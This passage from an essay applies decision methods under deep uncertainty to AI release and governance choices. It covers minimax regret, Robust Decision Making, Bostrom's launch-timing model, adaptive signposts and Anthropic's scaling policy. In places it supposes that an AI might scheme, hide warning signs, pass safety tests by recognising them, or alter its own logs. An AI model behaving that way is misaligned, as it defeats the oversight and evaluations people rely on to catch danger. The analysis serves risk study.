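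*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof of concept for an infra-Bayesian agent. The agent handles only simple problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical agents. It also found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where an agent's reward depends on someone's prediction of what it will do. The main achievement is turning the theory into a working program, since an agent that optimises for the worst case should do well on a worst-case measure.

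Other researchers have studied how quickly such agents can learn. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) considers an agent that chooses repeatedly among several options. Each option has a credal set unknown to the agent, and an adversary picks a distribution from that set every round. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best result it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give an efficient algorithm for one special case. Its total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth. They also show that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so these probably have no efficient algorithm.

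These learning results could eventually help a company that monitors thousands of agent runs and sees the outcome of each. They are much less useful to a government making a single decision about takeover risk, because it can't learn from repeated rounds.

Critics of worst-case rules also object that every option has a terrible worst case once the set of theories is wide enough to be realistic. Suppose the safety board includes a theory on which a careless rival causes a loss of 100 whatever the board does. Every option then has a worst case of 100, so the rule ranks them all equally. Minimax regret still picks safeguards, because all the options do equally badly under the new theory and so none has any regret there.

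But minimax regret gives little guidance when theories disagree about which option prevents the disaster. Suppose that under one theory the losses are 100 for deploying now, 100 for safeguards and 15 for cancelling, because only cancelling is safe. Under another they are 10, 10 and 100, because cancelling leaves the market to the careless rival. The largest regrets are then 85, 85 and 90, which barely separates the options. To get clearer guidance, the board would need a reason to exclude one of the theories or give it less weight.

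## Testing a plan against many futures and fixing the signs that would change it

The last section mostly treated the losses in the release decision as known, with only the probability p of misbehaviour in doubt. A real safety board would also be unsure how much damage the system could do and how well the safeguards would work. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) for such decisions around 2000. Analysts who use it start with the plans people are considering and look for the conditions under which each one fails, without first agreeing on probabilities.

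The method suits deep uncertainty, in which the parties can't agree on the model, the probabilities or how to value outcomes. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions in such conditions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. RAND's *Expert Insights* lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience among the areas where RAND uses RDM.

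### Running the release decision through many futures

The analysts begin by writing down what they don't know, the options, how each option leads to results, and how they will measure success. The board doesn't know the probability p that the system will misbehave, the loss D if it does, or the share e of that loss that safeguards would avert. It can deploy now, for an expected loss of pD, or add safeguards that cost 5 and deploy later, for an expected loss of 5 + p(1 − e)D. It wants the option with the smaller loss.

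The next step is to test each option against many combinations of p, D and e to find when it fails. Algebra is enough here, though a computer could try thousands of combinations. Safeguards save peD on average, so deploying now is the wrong choice when p is above 5/(eD), the figure in the table, and safeguards are the wrong choice when p is below it.

| Loss D, in millions of dollars | Safeguards avert 20% of it | Safeguards avert 80% of it |
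|---|---|---|
| 30 | 83% | 21% |
| 100 | 25% | 6.25% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

The earlier decision used only the 6.25% cell, which is why the calm forecaster's 1% and the worried forecaster's 25% led to different choices. In some other cells, they can agree on the action without agreeing on p. Both should want safeguards if the loss is 1,000 and safeguards avert 80% of it, and neither should if the loss is 30 and safeguards avert 20%.

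A single estimate of p would not show this. If the whole board accepted 13%, it should buy the safeguards in three of the six cells and refuse them in the other three, so it would still have to find out more about D and e.

The table also suggests investigating e first. The threshold varies by a factor of 133 between the corners of the table, and the board's disagreement about p accounts for a factor of 25. But nobody has a good way to measure the probability of scheming, whereas engineers can learn something about e by attacking the safeguards. If they found that e was 80%, everyone on the board would want safeguards for any loss above 625, whatever their estimate of p.

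The last step is to revise the plan. Deploying now does badly when the loss could be large, so the board might limit what the system can access. Suppose the limits add a fixed loss of 1 but reduce the possible loss from 100 to 30. The expected loss is then 1.3 if p is 1% and 8.5 if p is 25%, compared with 5.2 and 10 for the safeguards, so the restricted release is better at both ends of the range. The analysts then test the new plan, including in futures where the agent gets around the limits. If the agent always gets around them, the expected loss at 25% is 26, and the restricted release is worse than the safeguards.

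Real studies have too many unknowns for a small table. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, describe an early study by David Robalino and Lempert of whether governments should subsidise low-emission technology as well as tax carbon. The study's model had 30 uncertain inputs, and a search algorithm picked 1,611 varied futures that all reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000. Emissions in the middle of this century still differed between these futures by up to a factor of ten.

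Robalino and Lempert found that taxes and subsidies together could work better than taxes alone if buyers' preferences varied and either the technology became cheaper with scale or people learned about it by adopting it. Someone who thinks these conditions are unlikely can reject the subsidies without disputing the rest of the study.

### Robust satisficing and the return of the prior

RDM's developers usually recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures rather than the best plan for one of them. "Well enough" often means that the plan's regret is small. Part of the appeal, as Mogensen and Thorstad explain, is that the worst-case and Hurwicz rules use only the extremes of a range and leave out how well a plan does in between.

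They find no track record to support robust satisficing, because robust decision making (RDM) is young and the results of long-term policies take decades to appear. There is plenty of evidence that traditional methods fail under deep uncertainty, but it doesn't favour RDM over other alternatives. Any case for the rule therefore has to rest on whether it is reasonable in principle.

Their main worry is that calling a range of futures "wide" requires some way to measure it, and the measure can act as a prior. In the earlier case, the loss is 100 and safeguards avert 80% of it. Suppose the analysts test 25 values of p between 1% and 25% and count a plan as good enough if its regret is at most 2.

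| Spacing of the 25 values | Middle value | Deploying now is good enough in | Safeguards are good enough in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps (1%, 2%, 3% and so on) | 13% | 8 futures | 22 futures |
| Equal ratios (1%, 1.14%, 1.31% and so on) | 5% | 17 futures | 15 futures |

The comparison favours safeguards if the futures are spaced by equal steps, but deploying now if they are spaced by equal ratios. The middle value is the arithmetic mean of the two forecasters' estimates in the first case and the geometric mean in the second, so choosing the futures raises the earlier dispute about how to average those estimates. An analyst who gives every future equal weight is in effect applying the principle of indifference, perhaps without noticing.

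Defenders can reply that when evidence supports only a set of probabilities, no member of the set is the correct one, so a weight on a member is not a probability that it is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad take this reply seriously but note that writers on RDM often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that one of them is right. The reply is also much weaker when analysts count states of the world, such as possible sizes of the loss D, because exactly one of those is actual.

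The board can avoid the problem by not counting. The table of thresholds gives the conditions under which each plan fails, and people then judge how likely those conditions are. RDM's developers sometimes say this is the method's purpose: to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs rather than determine the best strategy. This is easier to defend than robust satisficing, but the board still has to choose a plan.

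If the board does want a rule, Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard of "well enough" to one based on regret. They compare futures to voters choosing between policies. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mix of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer taxes alone. If someone splits the mixed policy into two versions, each may get 30%, and taxes alone will win. This can't happen if voters approve every policy that meets a fixed standard. It can happen if the standard is based on regret, because adding an option can change the regret of the others. They also think a fixed standard suits catastrophes better, since the end of life on Earth would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it.

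The choice of a fixed standard can affect the result as much as the choice of a prior, though. If the board accepts an expected loss of up to 6, deploying now passes for any p up to 6% and safeguards pass only up to 5%. If it accepts 8, deploying now passes up to 8% and safeguards up to 15%. Moving the standard from 6 to 8 reverses the ranking, regardless of how the futures are spaced. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that some other voting rule, without a standard, might work even better.

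### Proposals and exercises for AI

Most work on using these methods for AI consists of proposals. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM to governments deciding which emergency capabilities to pay for. It suggests favouring capabilities that are useful in many futures or that give cheap protection against the worst ones. It warns that without an explicit process, governments may react to whichever risk is currently getting attention. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises policymakers to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising around one number. It also recommends that forecasters ask how their projections would change under different investment or diplomatic choices.

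Another idea is to build an open-source model of AI governance that generates tens of thousands of futures. Think tanks could adapt the model to test their own policies, which would help them notice failures that a few hand-written scenarios would miss. But if they all adapted the same model, they might all overlook the same failures.

RAND has run exercises about an AI crisis, using role-play rather than RDM. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which four groups played senior American officials responding to a massive cyberattack. Halfway through, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Their preferred responses had depended heavily on whom they blamed, and the responses to China, terrorists and a rogue AI were incompatible. Many participants wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, which would be useful no matter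 who had attacked. They also wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly so that they could tell which response to use.

Exercises like this can reveal gaps in a plan, but four runs of one scenario give no evidence about how often such a crisis would occur or whether the participants' ideas would work.

### Bostrom's range of risks

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most detailed published attempt to run an AI decision through a range of risk estimates, although it doesn't use RDM. Bostrom asks when launching AI far more capable than humans would be best for people alive today. He assumes that everyone dies if the launch fails, and that people have 40 years left on average without a launch. If it succeeds, he assumes they have 1,400, which is the life expectancy of someone who always keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

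On these assumptions, an immediate launch increases life expectancy if the risk of failure is below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. This is not a recommendation to accept a 97% risk, since the simplest model leaves out people's dislike of gambling with their lives and the possibility of waiting until AI is safer.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom then works out how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. These are some of the results without discounting future years.

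| Initial risk | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 35.5 years | 15.9 years | 4.9 years |

If the risk halves every year, people who start at 20% and 99% disagree by only 2.3 years about when to launch. Both would launch once the risk had fallen to about 3%, because after that the gain from another year of research is smaller than the loss from that year's deaths from other causes. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. People who disagree about today's risk could therefore agree on a rule for launching, provided they agreed on the rate of progress and could measure the risk as it fell. They have no way to measure it for a system that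 may be scheming.

The results also depend on values. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting future years of life by 3% a year changes the advice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. The same discount makes almost no difference if the risk halves every year. Counting future generations could matter even more, and Bostrom notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be justified for their sake. The statistician Olle Häggström calls the paper's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances.

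When Bostrom adds safety tests, he has to choose a prior. He gives equal weight to seven initial risks, from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. A system with risk r fails each test with probability r. Without safety work between tests, one pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. If he had chosen 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 99%, the initial average would have been 27%.

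With the tests, decision-makers can set the launch date according to the results instead of fixing it in advance. Bostrom stresses that this helps only if they are willing and able to respond to what the tests show. Riskier systems must also fail more often than safer ones, but a risky system that recognises the tests might pass them all.

### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to prefer policies that fit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Backup systems for power grids are a plausible example, because storms and human attackers also cause blackouts.

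This advice is attractive because a government can follow it without settling on a prior, but it can exclude policies that would do far more good if the risk is not negligible. Suppose a government is considering two policies that each cost 5. Better network security prevents ordinary losses of 6 and averts 20% of an AI catastrophe that would cost 1,000. Licensing for the most powerful models has no everyday benefit but averts 80% of the catastrophe.

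| Probability of catastrophe | Net benefit of network security | Net benefit of licensing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1% | 3 | 3 |
| 10% | 21 | 75 |

Network security is worth having at every probability, and it rightly passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Licensing fails the test, although it would be worth adopting at any probability above 0.6% if it were the only policy available. A government that rejects licensing because it fails the test is acting as if the probability is below 0.6%. If uncertainty about the risk prevents anyone from justifying a figure above 0.6%, it also prevents them from justifying one below it, so it is as much an objection to confident inaction as to confident restriction.

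Narayanan and Kapoor can still appeal to their view of the burden of proof, or to their belief that restrictions would probably increase the risk. If licensing made the catastrophe 10% worse, it would do more harm than good at every value of p, so learning more about p would not change the conclusion. The debate over licensing would then mainly concern e, including whether it is positive. Governments can get some evidence about e from how earlier licensing schemes worked, so it is a better subject for debate than the probability of extinction.

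### Plans that change when a threshold is crossed

A board can also choose a plan that changes as evidence arrives. It decides what to do now, which sign to watch (planners call this a signpost), what level of it would trigger a change and what that change would be. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* recommends that governments agree on signposts in advance and revisit their plans whenever conditions cross them.

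Planners can find good signposts by listing the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were wrong, which they call load-bearing. For a coding agent, one such assumption might be that it can't alter its own logs. The company can try to keep the assumption true by storing a copy of the logs elsewhere, watch for differences between the two copies, and prepare a way to shut the agent down if the assumption turns out to be false.

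The value of an adaptive plan depends on how reliable its warning sign is. In the case with a loss of 100, suppose the board deploys now but adds the safeguards if a warning sign appears. The sign appears before any damage 80% of the time if p is 25%, and appears as a false alarm 10% of the time if p is 1%.

| Plan | Expected loss at p = 1% | Expected loss at p = 25% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
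| Deploy now, whatever happens | 1 | 25 | 15 |
| Safeguards from the start | 5.2 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Deploy now, add safeguards if the sign appears | 1.4 | 13 | 3 |

The adaptive plan has the smallest maximum regret, but only if the sign appears in time for at least 72% of dangerous systems. If it appears in time for only half of them, the plan's maximum regret rises to 7.5, and the board should start with safeguards. A scheming system might hide the sign altogether, and the plan would then be no better than deploying now. A precursor that distinguishes well between two forecasters may still make a poor signpost, because it could come too late to act on.

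The interval between checks also matters, because a dangerous capability that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. According to Anthropic's page on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline in 2024, then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. Its earlier policy also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before models grew sixfold in scale, but Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. A longer interval allows more careful and informative tests but requires a larger buffer.

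### Anthropic's changing thresholds

Anthropic's policy began as a plan of this kind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old version defined AI capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, comprehensively rewrote it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

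Under the old policy, a model that crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready was a reason to pause. After the change, the decision also depends on what competitors are doing. This is defensible because a pause might only let a less careful rival take the lead. But companies without a lead are the most likely to face strong pressure to cut corners, so under the new condition Anthropic need not pause exactly when an advance commitment would have been most useful.

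In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He still prefers an open change to quietly breaking the old commitment later. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. Outsiders can't use this as a signpost because they can't tell from it when Anthropic would pause.

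Some thresholds have also proved hard to measure. In February Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to handle an unclear sign when the response takes little effort, but a long pause would be much harder to justify on the same evidence.

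The definition of that threshold was itself ambiguous. The February policy referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. If researchers became twice as productive but a shortage of computing power meant that progress sped up by only 30%, the model would cross the threshold under the second reading but not the first. The April revision specified faster progress in capabilities. The company revised the policy three more times by July, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. One of the changes was to the threshold for producing new chemical and biological weapons.

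A company should correct a badly defined threshold, but frequent revisions make it harder for outsiders to tell whether it is fixing a mistake or weakening a commitment. Publishing each change with its reasons helps, as does having someone else check. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers the company chooses.

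The new policy relies heavily on those reports, which Anthropic says quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Knowing p alone would not be enough to judge a release, since a p of 1% justifies safeguards in only one of the six cells in the table of thresholds. Readers also need the company's estimates of the possible loss and of how much its safeguards would reduce it, with ranges for both.

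Safety cases raise a similar problem. The illustrative one mentioned earlier claims that the probability of harm through scheming is below 1 in 40,000, which is 250 times smaller than the lowest threshold in the table. If the board fully accepted this claim, it would never buy the safeguards. But suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and that p would then be 25%. The overall probability rises to about 1.3%, which justifies buying the safeguards if they would avert 80% of a loss of 1,000. The board's doubt about the argument matters far more to this result than the 1 in 40,000, so a useful safety case should also state which findings would lead its authors to withdraw it.
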